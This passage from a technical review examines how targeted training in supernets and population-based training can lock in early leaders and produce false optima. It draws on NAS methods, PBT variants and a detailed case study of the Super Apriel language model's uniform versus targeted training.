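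Targeting by predictor is safer if the ranking settles early. Wang, Li and colleagues built their predictor after 30 epochs of training without targeting, then trained for the full 360 epochs and tested the predictor on 512 random networks. Tau between predicted and actual supernet accuracy was 0.89 after 30 epochs and 0.87 after 360. However, the largest networks need almost ten times as much computation as the smallest, and larger networks are usually more accurate, so size alone could explain much of this agreement. BestUp and WorstUp compare networks of about the same size, whose ranking may be much less stable.

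Rizeakos, Paisios and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-Driven Sub-Network Selection for On-Premise Retrieval-Augmented Factory Agents*, also found that the effect of targeting depended on size. They trained a language-model supernet to answer questions about factory manuals, sampling either from 11 preselected configurations or at random from the whole space. At the size they deployed, preselection scored higher on answer quality, at 0.783 against 0.738. At the smallest sizes, random sampling was better by 0.13 to 0.15, even though those sizes were among the 11 that received the concentrated training.

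### Supernet Shifting: uniform first, targeted later

In *Boosting Order-Preserving and Transferability for Neural Architecture Search*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) begin targeted training only after uniform training has finished. They found that a uniformly trained supernet separated good candidates from poor ones but ranked the best ones badly. For the top ten candidates in one search, tau between supernet and retrained accuracy was only 0.17.

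The Supernet Shifting method continues to train the supernet during the evolutionary search. In each generation, the program scores every candidate on validation data, calculates its gradient on training data, adds up all the gradients and updates the shared weights once. Most new candidates are variations on the current leaders, so the weights increasingly suit that part of the search space.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tracked five candidates that the search had found and five random ones. Error fell for the candidates from the search and stayed the same or rose for the random ones. This confirms that the supernet had specialised, but any group that received the extra training would probably have improved.

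Retraining provided an independent check. The researchers trained ten good candidates and 20 random ones from scratch on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and all ten did better than all 20. They also compared the ten candidates' ranking after retraining with the supernet's ranking at different points in the search. Agreement fell at first, then improved and levelled off after about 15 generations. Specialising the weights made the ranking more accurate in this test. But the space has 4²⁰ (about a trillion) candidates, so a comparison with 20 random ones would detect only a search that had gone badly wrong.

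The method also saved computation. A search with shortened uniform training and shifting took 120 GPU hours and found a network with 73.96% accuracy on ImageNet, while a search with full uniform training took 167 hours and found one with 73.91%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also reran earlier methods with and without shifting. The table gives ImageNet accuracies after retraining in two search spaces.

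| Supernet training | ShuffleNet, without → with (%) | MobileNet, without → with (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 74.01 → 74.28 | 73.42 → 74.01 |
| FairNAS | 74.03 → 74.36 | 73.39 → 74.13 |
| GreedyNAS | 74.17 → 74.17 | 73.59 → 73.82 |
| AttentiveNAS | 74.22 → 74.38 | 74.12 → 74.23 |

Without shifting, both targeted methods beat both even-handed ones in each space, so a second group confirmed the benefit of targeting. But even-handed training followed by shifting beat GreedyNAS, whether or not GreedyNAS also used shifting. Delaying the targeting may therefore keep most of its benefit while giving candidates that start slowly more time. The differences are small, though, and each figure comes from one network.

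Shifting can still favour networks that learn quickly. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues used it to adapt a supernet to a new dataset, the search tended to choose smaller networks. They suspect that simpler architectures have an early advantage because they converge faster. The risk is the same as with candidates A and B, but greater here because the output layer starts untrained. The program rescores candidates in later generations, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody has verified whether comparisons in an "ever-changing supernet" are fair.

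### A search that measures improvement

He, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary Multi-objective Architecture Search Framework*, tried to consider more than networks' current scores. Their system, EMARS, searches for networks that detect COVID-19 in three-dimensional lung scans. After ten epochs of uniform training, it keeps a population of 20 networks and trains them all equally. It then replaces half of them with new ones, some drawn at random.

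He and colleagues warn that favouring networks merely because the search has sampled them often would worsen the Matthew effect. They instead calculate each network's "potential", which should show whether its accuracy is growing. If a network had accuracy f at each epoch e when the search sampled it, its potential is

P = Σ e·f / Σ e².

This is the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin, which makes it a poor measure of growth. A network that scored 60% at epochs 10 and 20 has a potential of 3.6. One that rose from 50% at epoch 40 to 70% at epoch 50 has a potential of only 1.3. The formula therefore favours networks that did well early, whether or not they are still improving.

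The results fit this criticism. A search guided only by potential concentrated on networks it had already found and, according to He and colleagues, got trapped in local optima. Also selecting for accuracy kept the search exploring. A search for accuracy, potential and small size found networks that reached 88.1% after retraining on one of three datasets, compared with 84.3% for potential alone and 81.0% for accuracy alone. On another dataset, accuracy alone did equally well. These results support combining objectives, but without a uniformly trained control they do not show that EMARS avoided the Matthew effect.

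### Schedules that ignore the scores

Two papers from late 2025 divide training among networks by size instead of score. *Progressive Supernet Training for Efficient Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2025) shows why this division matters, using an image generator that can run at full depth or with fewer layers. It measures quality by FID, a distance between generated and real images (lower is better).

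| Share of training for the shallow version | Full version (FID) | Shallow version (FID) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.96 | 2.68 | Full |
| 100% | 2.32 | 2.15 | Shallow |

Which version scores better depends on how training is divided between them. When the shallow version gets all the training, it beats the full one, but its 2.15 is worse than the 1.96 that the full version reaches when it gets most of the training. If a search had committed to the shallow version, scoring both again would have confirmed a false optimum. The proposed schedule trains mostly the full version early on and the shallow one later.

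In *GrowTAS*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) use the opposite order for image-recognition transformers. They found that a large network built around a trained small one keeps most of its accuracy, whereas a small network cut out of a trained large one does not. GrowTAS therefore samples uniformly among small networks for the first half of training or slightly less, then uniformly among all sizes. An optional final stage freezes the small networks' weights and trains the rest for another 10 to 20 epochs.

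At six million parameters, GrowTAS reached 75.2% on ImageNet, compared with 74.7% for uniform sampling throughout training. At ten million, the two were almost equal, at 77.0% and 76.9%. Extending the first stage from 250 to 400 of the 500 epochs raised the smaller network to 75.3% but lowered the larger one to 76.3%.

Lee and colleagues also compared GrowTAS directly with PreNAS, an earlier method that uses targeted training. PreNAS picks a handful of candidates before training, six out of 200 million in one case, and trains only those. Lee and colleagues scored 200 random networks of about six million parameters from each method's supernet. Many of the PreNAS networks did poorly, while most of the GrowTAS networks did well. The low scores in the PreNAS supernet therefore largely reflected missing training and didn't show how well the networks it had passed over could perform.

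Yet the best accuracy was 77.1% in both supernets. Training all the candidates did not reveal a better one, so PreNAS had apparently not chosen badly. In this test, targeting lost no accuracy for a user who needs one model of a known size. GrowTAS is more useful if the size limit may change, because PreNAS would have to select and train new candidates.

### Could these searches have noticed a better candidate?

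The methods differ in how well their tests could have detected a false optimum. For example, comparison with a uniform search that uses the same amount of compute shows whether targeting helped overall, but not whether both searches missed a better candidate.

| Method | Winner retrained from scratch? | Uniform search at equal cost? | Could a neglected better candidate have shown up? |
|---|---|---|---|
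| GreedyNAS | Yes | Yes | Only if it scored well before it was trained, except on NAS-Bench-Macro |
| AttentiveNAS | No | Nearly: equal epochs, some extra computation | Sometimes, if WorstUp happened to train it |
| Supernet Shifting | Yes | Yes, and the uniform search cost more | Only through the uniform first stage or the 20 random networks |
| EMARS | Yes | No | Only if it entered the population at random |
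| GrowTAS | No | Equal epochs | Yes, among networks of similar size |

GreedyNAS and Supernet Shifting therefore provide good evidence that targeting improves the average result of a search, but much weaker evidence that any particular winner was the right choice. A simple addition would be to record the candidates the search rejects and retrain a random sample of them alongside the winner. This would show how often the search rejects networks as good as the ones it keeps, although the sample could miss a rare exceptional candidate.

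## Population-based training: copying the early leaders

Early scores can also determine which candidates get trained when the candidates don't share a supernet. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced a search of this kind for hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves a model's weights. The method trains a group of models in parallel and regularly overwrites the weakest with copies of the strongest. The hyperparameters change during training, so the search finds a schedule of values instead of one fixed set.

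### How the copying works

In one common version, each model (a "worker") starts with its own random weights and settings. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Train every worker for a fixed number of steps.
2. Score all the workers, usually on validation data.
3. Overwrite each worker in the bottom 20% with the weights and settings of a random worker from the top 20%.
4. Multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random.

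The search takes about as long as training one model, since the workers run side by side. Jaderberg and colleagues compared population-based training with random search using the same number of workers but no copying. On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional games, it averaged 106% of the human level, compared with 93% for random search. In English-to-German translation, it scored 22.65 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, compared with 22.30 for a heavily tuned baseline. It also produced a learning-rate schedule much like the hand-tuned one.

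Jaderberg and colleagues nonetheless call the method "inherently greedy". Settings that pay off late have to survive every comparison before then.

### Why a high learning rate gets overwritten

The learning rate is the clearest case. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) explains the trade-off with a model in which the loss (the error that training reduces) is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. A high rate makes fast progress along the flat directions, but random noise in the updates keeps the weights bouncing across the steep ones. A lower rate reduces the bouncing and so lowers the loss immediately, but it slows progress along the flat directions.

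A version with two weights, x and y, shows what this does to a population. The loss is ½x² + ½(0.01)y². If a weight has curvature h and noise σ, a step with learning rate α changes the average of its square, A, to

(1 − αh)²A + (αhσ)².

For x, both h and σ are 1. For y, h is 0.01 and there is no noise. Let y start at 10 and the average of x² start at 1/3, where a rate of 0.5 keeps it. The table gives the average loss for three schedules.

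| Step | Rate 0.5 throughout | Rate 0.05 throughout | 0.5 until step 200, then 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 20 | 0.576 | 0.523 | 0.576 |
| 60 | 0.441 | 0.484 | 0.441 |
| 200 | 0.234 | 0.422 | 0.234 |
| 220 | 0.222 | 0.414 | 0.099 |

If the search compares the workers every 20 steps, the low rate wins the first comparison and its worker overwrites the other. Even if a worker returned to 0.5 by chance, it would lose again at step 40, by 0.568 to 0.496. The best schedule in the table would have cut the final loss to about a quarter of what the low rate achieves, but the search deletes it at step 20. After that, the search compares only descendants of the low-rate worker, so it cannot detect the mistake from later scores. If the first comparison had been at step 60, the high rate would have won.

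Wu and colleagues prove that greedy choices are optimal in their model if there is no noise, or if the curvature and noise are the same in every direction. Neural networks rarely meet either condition. In experiments with a different method, gradient-based tuning, looking 100 steps ahead still gave learning rates that were too low by multiple orders of magnitude.

### A single surviving ancestor

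Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two of their experiments, one on image generation and one on an Atari game. In both, every final model descended from a single starting model, although some other lineages had lasted a long time.

If all the workers share one ancestor, that is poor evidence that the search found the best line. Copying can end lines but not start them, so the number of lines can only fall. The image-generation run had 45 workers and about 200 rounds of copying. Even if its scores had been pure chance, the workers would have shared one ancestor after about 150 rounds on average.

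The survivors' scores are fair to compare with each other in one respect, because workers that run in step have all had the same amount of training. This includes the copies, which inherit their donors' training along with their weights. But the search is unfair to the lines it overwrote, which had no chance to improve further.

Small populations have fewer lineages to lose when workers copy the early leaders. Population-based training did slightly worse than random search on two of four Atari games with 10 workers, but better on all four with 80.

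### Judging weights by how fast they improve

Two of the original authors later described the fault and proposed a remedy. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, observed that the original method often cuts the learning rate from the start, whereas good hand-tuned schedules keep it high for much of the training. Their version, FIRE PBT, divides the workers into groups. The first group copies whichever of its workers has the best current score, as before. The second group has to produce weights that improve quickly under the first group's settings. Extra workers called evaluators measure this:

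1. An evaluator copies the weights of a worker in the second group.
2. It takes the settings of the best worker in the first group.
3. It trains with them and records its validation scores.

The program compares two evaluators' curves from the point where both have reached the same score and favours the one that then climbs higher. If an evaluator is improving significantly faster than the first group's best worker, that worker copies the evaluator's weights. Further groups can prepare weights for the second group in the same way.

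In the two-weight example, an evaluator could copy the high-rate worker at step 20 and continue training at the low rate. By step 40 its loss would be 0.434, compared with 0.496 for the worker that used the low rate throughout. The evaluator would therefore reveal progress that the direct comparison at step 20 did not show.

FIRE PBT assumes that if two networks have similar scores and train with similar settings, the one improving faster will end up better. The condition about settings is essential because comparing improvement rates alone can still favour the wrong candidate. In the earlier example where the curves of A and B cross, A improves faster than B when both score 61.8, but B ends up better.

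Dalibard and Jaderberg tested the method by tuning the learning rate of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. They ran each search five times, then trained a network from scratch with each resulting schedule.

| Method | Workers | Test accuracy after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 50 | 71.69 |
| FIRE PBT | 22 | 76.04 |
| FIRE PBT | 36 | 76.36 |
| FIRE PBT | 50 | 76.51 |
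| Hand-tuned schedule | 50 | 76.60 |

(For the hand-tuned schedule, the 50 workers tried different overall scales of the learning rate.)

The original method scored almost five points lower than a hand-tuned schedule that researchers already knew. Retraining from scratch rules out unlucky weights, so the schedules themselves were at fault. The comparison with the hand-tuned schedule showed that 71.69% was poor. Retraining alone would not have shown this, because the original method's schedules did about as well from scratch as they had during the search.

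FIRE PBT also learned faster and scored higher than the original method and random search on two simulated robot tasks. However, a single ImageNet search with 50 workers took about 200 days of computing on one core of a Google TPU chip.

### The order reverses with longer training

The strongest recent evidence of the fault comes from Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*. They trained 32 workers to control simulated robots and compared population-based training (PBT), which copied workers every million steps, with random search, in which every worker trains to the end. The table gives scores after 50 million and one billion steps, averaged over seven runs with the extremes left out.

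| Task | Random search, 50M → 1B | PBT, 50M → 1B | MF-PBT, 50M → 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 → 17,713 | 8,348 → 16,171 | 9,266 → 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 → 2,498 | 2,542 → 2,519 | 2,579 → 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 → 9,050 | 6,820 → 7,900 | 7,115 → 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 → 5,503 | 4,914 → 5,143 | 5,154 → 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 → 7,005 | 3,822 → 3,870 | 3,852 → 9,545 |

After 50 million steps, PBT was level with random search or ahead of it on every task except Humanoid. After a billion, it was behind random search on every task except Hopper. On Walker2D, PBT had almost stopped improving, while random search had more than doubled its score. A researcher who stopped at 50 million steps would have concluded that copying helped on Walker2D.

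Doulazmi and colleagues identify two causes. One is the learning-rate trap described above, which can also affect settings that control how much a model explores. The other is loss of variety as the workers become copies of a few early leaders. To isolate the second cause, they fixed all the settings and copied only weights. PBT still fell behind independent workers on some tasks, so copying can do harm even when no settings are being tuned. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, copying weights alone helped, but PBT did worse once it also tuned the settings.

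Their own method, MF-PBT, tests long-term performance by letting some workers train longer before comparing them. Workers are split into four groups of eight and copy others in their own group every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps, depending on the group. They can also copy between groups, under rules that protect the slower groups. If a worker from a slower group scores higher, a weak worker in a faster group copies both its weights and its settings. When a slower group copies from a faster one, it takes only the weights and keeps its own settings. MF-PBT had the highest score on all five tasks at both lengths.

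Most of the single-group versions that copied every 10, 25 or 50 million steps also beat random search. Copying therefore helped when the lines trained long enough between comparisons. The best interval was 50 million steps on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah, but someone running a search on a new task would not know the best interval in advance.

### Better tuning can be greedier

Several later versions replace the random changes to the settings with Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of past results to predict which settings will bring the largest gain. *To be greedy, or not to be* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) shows that this can make the fault worse. In theory, these versions approach the results of the greediest schedule, which is not necessarily the best.

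*Efficient Evolutionary Hyperparameter Optimization for Deep Learning* (Chebykin, 2026) reports that on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, one Bayesian version led after about 5,000 steps and another after about 10,000. FIRE PBT was the worst at first but the best by the end. On the simulated robot tasks, however, the Bayesian versions usually did better and FIRE PBT did poorly on most, so pursuing quick gains is not always a mistake. FIRE PBT also needs about ten times as many evaluations as the other versions.

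The same group then tried to avoid having to guess the interval between comparisons. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) describes a method that starts with short intervals and, when progress stalls, restarts with intervals twice as long. Each restart gives half the workers new random weights. It shrinks the other workers' weights to a fifth of their size and adds noise to them. This removes some of the early leaders' advantage without discarding everything they have learned.

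With eight workers on eight tasks, the restarting method beat four of the five earlier versions, even when each of those used the best of four intervals for each task. The fifth, also Bayesian, scored slightly higher with this tuning, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each tuned version used four times as much compute. In tests that changed one part of the restarting method at a time, a constant interval did far worse than the other ways of setting it.

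### Language models

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applies population-based training to language models, using reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as puzzles and coding. The workers run at different speeds, so comparing their latest scores would favour those that had used more compute. Xu and colleagues therefore compare workers after equal amounts of computing time. They overwrite a worker only if it is in the bottom quarter and trails the leader by more than a set margin, which gives more time to promising lines that are slightly behind.

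Eight workers that could copy one another had higher average scores than eight independent ones on all four benchmarks. Using the average somewhat favours copying, since replacing the weakest workers raises it even if the best worker is no better. When the initial settings were poor, the copying population kept improving on a puzzle benchmark while the independent workers lost their early gains. Copying can therefore help a search recover from bad settings, which is an advantage over running every worker independently to the end.

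### Copies instead of shared weights

Candidates in a supernet share weights, so training a leader also changes its rivals, and the program can still score a neglected candidate at any time. In population-based training, each worker trains independently after copying a leader's weights. A candidate whose weights are overwritten gets no indirect training from the leaders, and the program can score it later only if someone saved its weights.

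This separation also makes it easier to run a clean control. A researcher can pick a few workers at random at the start and let them train to the end without copying or being overwritten. The main search cannot affect their weights, whereas in a supernet it would. With 50 workers in the main search, five extra workers for the control would add 10% to the compute.

The protected workers also need a chance to lower their learning rate before the final comparison. In the two-weight example, a protected high-rate worker reaches a loss of 0.222 at step 220 if its rate never changes, but 0.099 if the rate drops for the last 20 steps. Results also depend on luck, especially in reinforcement learning, so a single protected worker that overtakes the population is weak evidence until other runs with the same schedule do the same.

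## Super Apriel: targeted and uniform training compared in a language model

Super Apriel is a 15-billion-parameter language model that the business software company ServiceNow released in April 2026. It is a supernet, in which each of the 48 layers contains four interchangeable mechanisms. A placement is a choice of one mechanism for every layer, and there are about 7.9 × 10²⁸ possible placements. Ostapenko and colleagues first trained the placements uniformly, then concentrated training on eight. They recognised that this could produce false optima, and they compared targeted and uniform training in a smaller model.

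### Four mechanisms in every layer

The mechanisms differ in how a layer takes account of earlier text, which a language model handles as tokens (words or parts of words).

| Mechanism | Use of earlier text | Relative cost per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | Compares each token with every earlier one | 1.00 |
| Sliding-window attention | Compares each token with the latest 4,096 | 0.48 |
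| Kimi Delta Attention | Keeps a summary of fixed size, whose parts fade at separate rates | 0.21 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Keeps a summary of fixed size that fades at a single rate | 0.14 |

Ostapenko and colleagues estimated these costs from the speed of 84 mixed placements. A placement's total cost is roughly the sum of its layers' costs, and ranges from 48 when every layer uses full attention to 6.7 when every layer uses Gated DeltaNet.

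The mechanisms started from the attention weights of Apriel, an existing ServiceNow model with full attention in every layer. Apriel was also the teacher in the next stage, distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another. At each step, the program picked a mechanism for every layer at random (local sampling) and updated only the weights of those mechanisms. According to the model card for *SuperApriel-15b-Base*, the version released from the end of this stage, distillation used 266 billion tokens. After the first 197 billion, the team switched to a newer version of the teacher and kept the trained weights of the two mechanisms that require the least computation.

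Two random placements use the same mechanism in 12 of the 48 layers on average, so a step that trains one also trains about a quarter of the other.

### Finding the best placement at each cost

The search does not ask placements to solve problems, which would take too long. It uses solutions that the teacher wrote to three sets of competition mathematics problems, and measures how probable each placement makes them. For a solution of N tokens, the score is essentially

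S(x) = (1/N) Σ log p_x(token | the problem and the tokens before it),

where p_x is the probability that placement x assigns. A high score means that the placement closely imitates the teacher on this material. Ostapenko and colleagues checked on a random sample of placements that the score correlated with the share of problems solved, but they warn that the two may diverge for some placements.

One evaluation takes seconds, which is still far too slow for 10²⁸ placements. The search therefore fits a predictor that adds up a term for the mechanism in each layer and a term for each pair of neighbouring mechanisms:

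predicted score = Σ a_i(x_i) + Σ b_i(x_i, x_{i+1}).

There are 192 single-layer terms and 752 pair terms, plus four for the overall number of layers of each type. By default, the search works as follows:

1. Score 1,000 varied placements in the supernet and fit the predictor to the results.
2. Calculate the placement with the highest predicted score at every cost.
3. Pick 500 promising placements. For most of them, subtract an allowance for uncertainty from the prediction, which favours safe choices. For the rest, add the allowance, which favours placements that might turn out better than expected.
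4. Score these 500 in the supernet, refit the predictor and return to step 2, for four rounds in all.

Step 2 finds the predictor's exact optimum, even though it can't examine every placement. It goes through the layers in order. Two partial placements that end in the same mechanism and contain the same number of each type of mechanism use the same resources and can be continued in the same ways, so the program keeps only the better one. At the last layer, about 80,000 partial placements remain, and the whole calculation takes seconds.

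The search produces a frontier, which is the best placement found at each level of compute. Ostapenko and colleagues picked seven presets from searches like this and added an eighth that uses full attention in every layer. The table gives each preset's number of layers of each type, speed when generating 32,000 tokens, and average accuracy after fine-tuning.

| Full attention | Sliding window | Kimi Delta | Gated DeltaNet | Speed | Accuracy (%) |
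|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0× | 74.2 |
| 13 | 32 | 1 | 2 | 2.0× | 71.8 |
| 12 | 26 | 6 | 4 | 2.9× | 71.1 |
| 3 | 25 | 4 | 16 | 4.8× | 69.7 |
| 0 | 30 | 5 | 13 | 6.1× | 65.3 |
| 0 | 30 | 5 | 13 | 6.2× | 66.8 |
| 0 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 6.9× | 60.2 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 33 | 10.7× | 57.2 |

(Two presets have the same mix but arrange it differently.)

The predictor learns only from the supernet's current weights. If one mechanism has had too little training, the predictor's terms for it will be too low in every layer, and the search will avoid it even in placements that nobody has scored. More evaluations at the same checkpoint would not correct this.

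### The argument and four hypotheses

Ostapenko and colleagues expected the ranking of placements to settle partway through training. If so, a search could start with uniform training and switch to targeted training once the best placements are clear.

The difficulty is knowing when to switch, because a new evaluation after a premature switch would be circular. Whether the selected placements were the right choice is, in the paper's words, "not falsifiable from targeted training alone". Ostapenko and colleagues therefore used uniform training as a control and tested four hypotheses:

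| Hypothesis | Prediction | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Landscape drift | Rankings change measurably even under uniform training | Rejected |
| Frontier fragility | Placements on the frontier change rank more than middling ones | Varies between passages |
| Targeted training | Targeting widens the gap between presets and random placements | Confirmed on the small model |
| Hybrid stability | Mixing targeted and uniform steps improves the presets and keeps the ranking intact | Rejected on the small model |

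The small model has 0.5 billion parameters and 24 layers, each with the same four mechanisms. It was built from Qwen2-0.5B, a public model unrelated to Apriel, and distilled uniformly for 60,000 steps.

### How stable the rankings were

Ostapenko and colleagues scored the same 1,000 random placements, which they call canaries, at each checkpoint of uniform distillation. Spearman's rho between the scores at the earliest checkpoint they measured and those at the last was above 0.98 for both models, so they rejected the first hypothesis.

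The ranking was less stable among the top canaries. Kendall's W across all the checkpoints was about 1 for the full set of canaries, but among the top 5% by final score it was 0.77 for the small model and 0.88 for the large one. With m checkpoints, the average rho between pairs of them is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), so for ten checkpoints these values would correspond to average correlations of 0.74 and 0.87.

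Some decline in correlation is expected in any narrow group, because candidates with similar scores easily change places. If all the scores followed a bell curve and early and final scores had a correlation of 0.98, the correlation within the top 5% would be only about 0.88, even if the leaders' scores were as steady as everyone else's.

A search must find the best placement at each cost, not just the best overall, so Ostapenko and colleagues sorted the canaries by cost and examined groups of 200 with similar costs. In both models, more than half of a group's top ten at an early checkpoint were still in the top ten at the end, and the top 50 hardly changed. By chance, only 5% of the top ten and 25% of the top 50 would have stayed.

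They also compared the early and final rankings of the canaries whose final scores were close to the best in their group. The two rankings agreed well in the small model, but in the large one they agreed poorly at costs between 16 and 23 for checkpoints up to step 24,000 of about 34,000. If these costs are on the scale given above, three of the seven presets lie in that range.

The learning rate may explain the timing. The step counts suggest that the large model's checkpoints come from the last part of its distillation, when the learning rate stayed constant for 25,090 steps and then fell to zero over another 10,000. If so, the order of the leaders settled only after the learning rate began to fall. The two mechanisms that use the least compute would also have had 197 billion tokens of training before the first of these checkpoints, so the high early correlation would be weak evidence that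 rankings settle soon after training begins. The small model provides better evidence because it had no earlier distillation.

The comparison among leaders has two other limitations. First, Ostapenko and colleagues chose the leading group by final score, which leaves out any canary that led early and then fell far behind. A hasty search would have picked such a canary. The top-ten overlap does count these cases. Second, the canaries are random placements, and the best of 200 may be much worse than one that a search has optimised, so the stability of the presets' own ranks is still unknown.

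Ostapenko and colleagues consider the risk of choosing early mild because early leaders stayed near the final frontier. This is reasonable for canaries under uniform training, where an early choice would often have missed the best canary at a given cost, but probably not by much.

### Is the frontier less stable?

The paper's statements about its second hypothesis do not fully agree. A caption treats the fall in W among the leaders as confirmation and cites the small model's 0.77. The main text calls the hypothesis partly confirmed, based on the large model's results, and the summary adds that the small model's results do not confirm it.

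The disagreement comes partly from the two measures. By W, the small model's leaders were less stable than the large model's, but within groups of similar speed the opposite was true. The top 5% by W is chosen without regard to speed, so it probably contains mostly slow placements with a lot of full attention. The hypothesis concerns the best placements at each speed, so the speed groups test it more directly. In those groups, the leaders were more stable than the middling placements for the small model and less stable for the large one, so the evidence supports the hypothesis only for the large model.

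Even the contrast between the two models is uncertain. A canary counted as a leader if it came within 50 points of the best score in its group in the small model, and within 0.05 points in the large model. The scales differ because Ostapenko and colleagues did not normalise the small model's scores. If 0.05 is a narrower margin relative to the spread of the scores, that alone would lower the large model's correlation.

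### Three ways to continue training

The stability results all come from uniform training, so they can't show what targeting does. To test that, Ostapenko and colleagues ran a search on the small model to find presets for it, then continued its distillation in three ways. Each used the same data, number of steps and settings:

- Uniform training drew a random placement at every step.
- Targeted training cycled through the presets.
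- Hybrid training used a preset half the time and a random placement the other half.

They followed the scores of both the presets and a set of random canaries:

| Training | Canaries | Presets |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Improved most | Improved more slowly at first, then finished highest |
| Hybrid | Improved less | Improved faster at first, then fell behind uniform |
| Targeted | Improved slightly | Improved faster at first, then fell behind uniform |

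The canaries improved a little under targeted training even though the program never sampled them. Ostapenko and colleagues suggest that this happened because the canaries share mechanisms with the presets. In a model with 24 layers and four mechanisms, a random canary matches any given preset in six layers on average.

The third hypothesis held, since targeting widened the gap between presets and canaries. The reason for the wider gap is more interesting. Let P and C be the final scores of the presets and canaries, with subscripts for targeted (t) and uniform (u) training. Then

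(P_t − C_t) − (P_u − C_u) = (C_u − C_t) − (P_u − P_t).

Both brackets on the right are positive because both groups ended higher under uniform training. The gap can therefore only have widened because targeting held back the canaries more than the presets. Someone who ran only the targeted version would have seen the presets improve and pull ahead, with no sign that uniform training would have made them better still.

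This result is surprising because targeting gave the presets' own weights more updates. Under uniform training, each mechanism in a layer gets a quarter of the updates. Suppose instead that the program cycles through four presets, and that in some layer three of them use a sliding window and one uses Gated DeltaNet. The sliding window then gets 75% of that layer's updates and Gated DeltaNet 25%. Averaged over the four presets, the mechanism that a preset uses gets

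0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

of the updates. In general, this average is the sum of the squared shares, which with four mechanisms is never below a quarter. The presets' weights therefore had at least as much training as under uniform sampling, and probably much more, but the extra updates eventually helped them less.

One possible explanation is that mechanisms train better with varied neighbours. A mechanism trained alongside many combinations of other layers has to imitate the teacher's layer accurately, whereas one always trained alongside the same few combinations can adapt to their particular errors, which may bring quick gains but limit later ones. The experiment does not test this. Ostapenko and colleagues also report no repeat runs, so chance could account for some of the difference in the final scores.

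They rejected the fourth hypothesis because hybrid training slowed the canaries' progress without giving better presets in the end. But under that hypothesis, hybrid training should also keep the ranking intact. The reported average scores show that hybrid training was less efficient on this model, but not whether it disturbed the ranking.

### Did any preset turn out to be a false optimum?

The experiment did not identify a false optimum. That would have required finding a preset that led at its cost after targeted training, and a rival of similar cost that beat it after equal training. Ostapenko and colleagues report only averages for the two groups, so a single canary could have overtaken a preset without the averages showing it. They also don't report a new search at the end of each run, which could have found better placements outside both groups.

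A wrong choice was also unlikely, because the presets came from a supernet that had already been trained uniformly, and small-model rankings were stable from the earliest checkpoints. A stricter experiment would pick presets from a very early checkpoint, train one copy on them and another uniformly, and search again in the uniform copy. It would then train the presets from both searches equally.

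The results still favour uniform training for distilling the small model, since it produced better presets as well as better canaries. This advantage doesn't depend on whether false optima exist.

### Fine-tuning the full model

Ostapenko and colleagues nevertheless chose targeted training for the last stage of the 15-billion-parameter model, because lessons from the small model had not reliably transferred to the large one and they wanted to concentrate training on placements that people would use. They picked the presets only after distillation had ended, which avoids the most obvious form of premature choice. But the final stage fine-tunes the model on new data, and the stability results cover only distillation, so rankings that settled during distillation could change during fine-tuning.

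A matched control would start from the same distilled model and fine-tune it uniformly, on the same data and for as long. None of the three fine-tuning runs provides one for the released model:

| Run | Placements trained | Tokens (billion) | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full supernet | Random (global sampling) | 137 | Without tool use |
| Single placement | The 6.2× preset | 40 | Without tool use |
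| Released model | Seven presets and full attention throughout | 60 | With tool use |

The first two runs come closest to a fair comparison because they used the same kind of data. On four sets of mathematics problems, the 6.2× preset averaged 74.2% after distillation and 90.9% after it was fine-tuned on its own. Ostapenko and colleagues report that the fine-tuned score is 4.7 points above the full-supernet run, which implies 86.2% for uniform training, the same score the preset got in the released model.

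The preset's mechanisms received similar amounts of training in the two runs, despite the different token totals. In the full-supernet run, each mechanism in each layer received about a quarter of the 137 billion tokens, or 34 billion. In the single-placement run, each of the preset's mechanisms received all 40 billion. The single-placement run's 4.7-point advantage may therefore come more from training with fixed neighbours than from extra updates. In the small model, by contrast, uniform training did better by the end. The Super Apriel comparison used one preset, with no reported repeats, so it is only weak evidence that targeting helps more at the larger size.

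It also doesn't show whether this preset was the best choice for its speed. To find out, Ostapenko and colleagues would have had to train another placement of similar speed on 40 billion tokens, preferably one that led in the full-supernet run.

The eight placements in the released model can be compared because they were trained in the same targeted run. Their ranking on the four mathematics sets changed little during fine-tuning (Spearman's rho of 0.88), probably in large part because slower placements tend to score higher. However, two presets of similar speed changed places. The 6.9× preset led the 6.2× preset by 76.2% to 74.2% before fine-tuning and trailed it by 82.9% to 86.2% afterwards. A search that dropped the 6.2× preset after the first comparison would have missed this reversal. Without one set of school-level problems, though, the 6.2× preset leads both times.

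### Errors in the cost estimates

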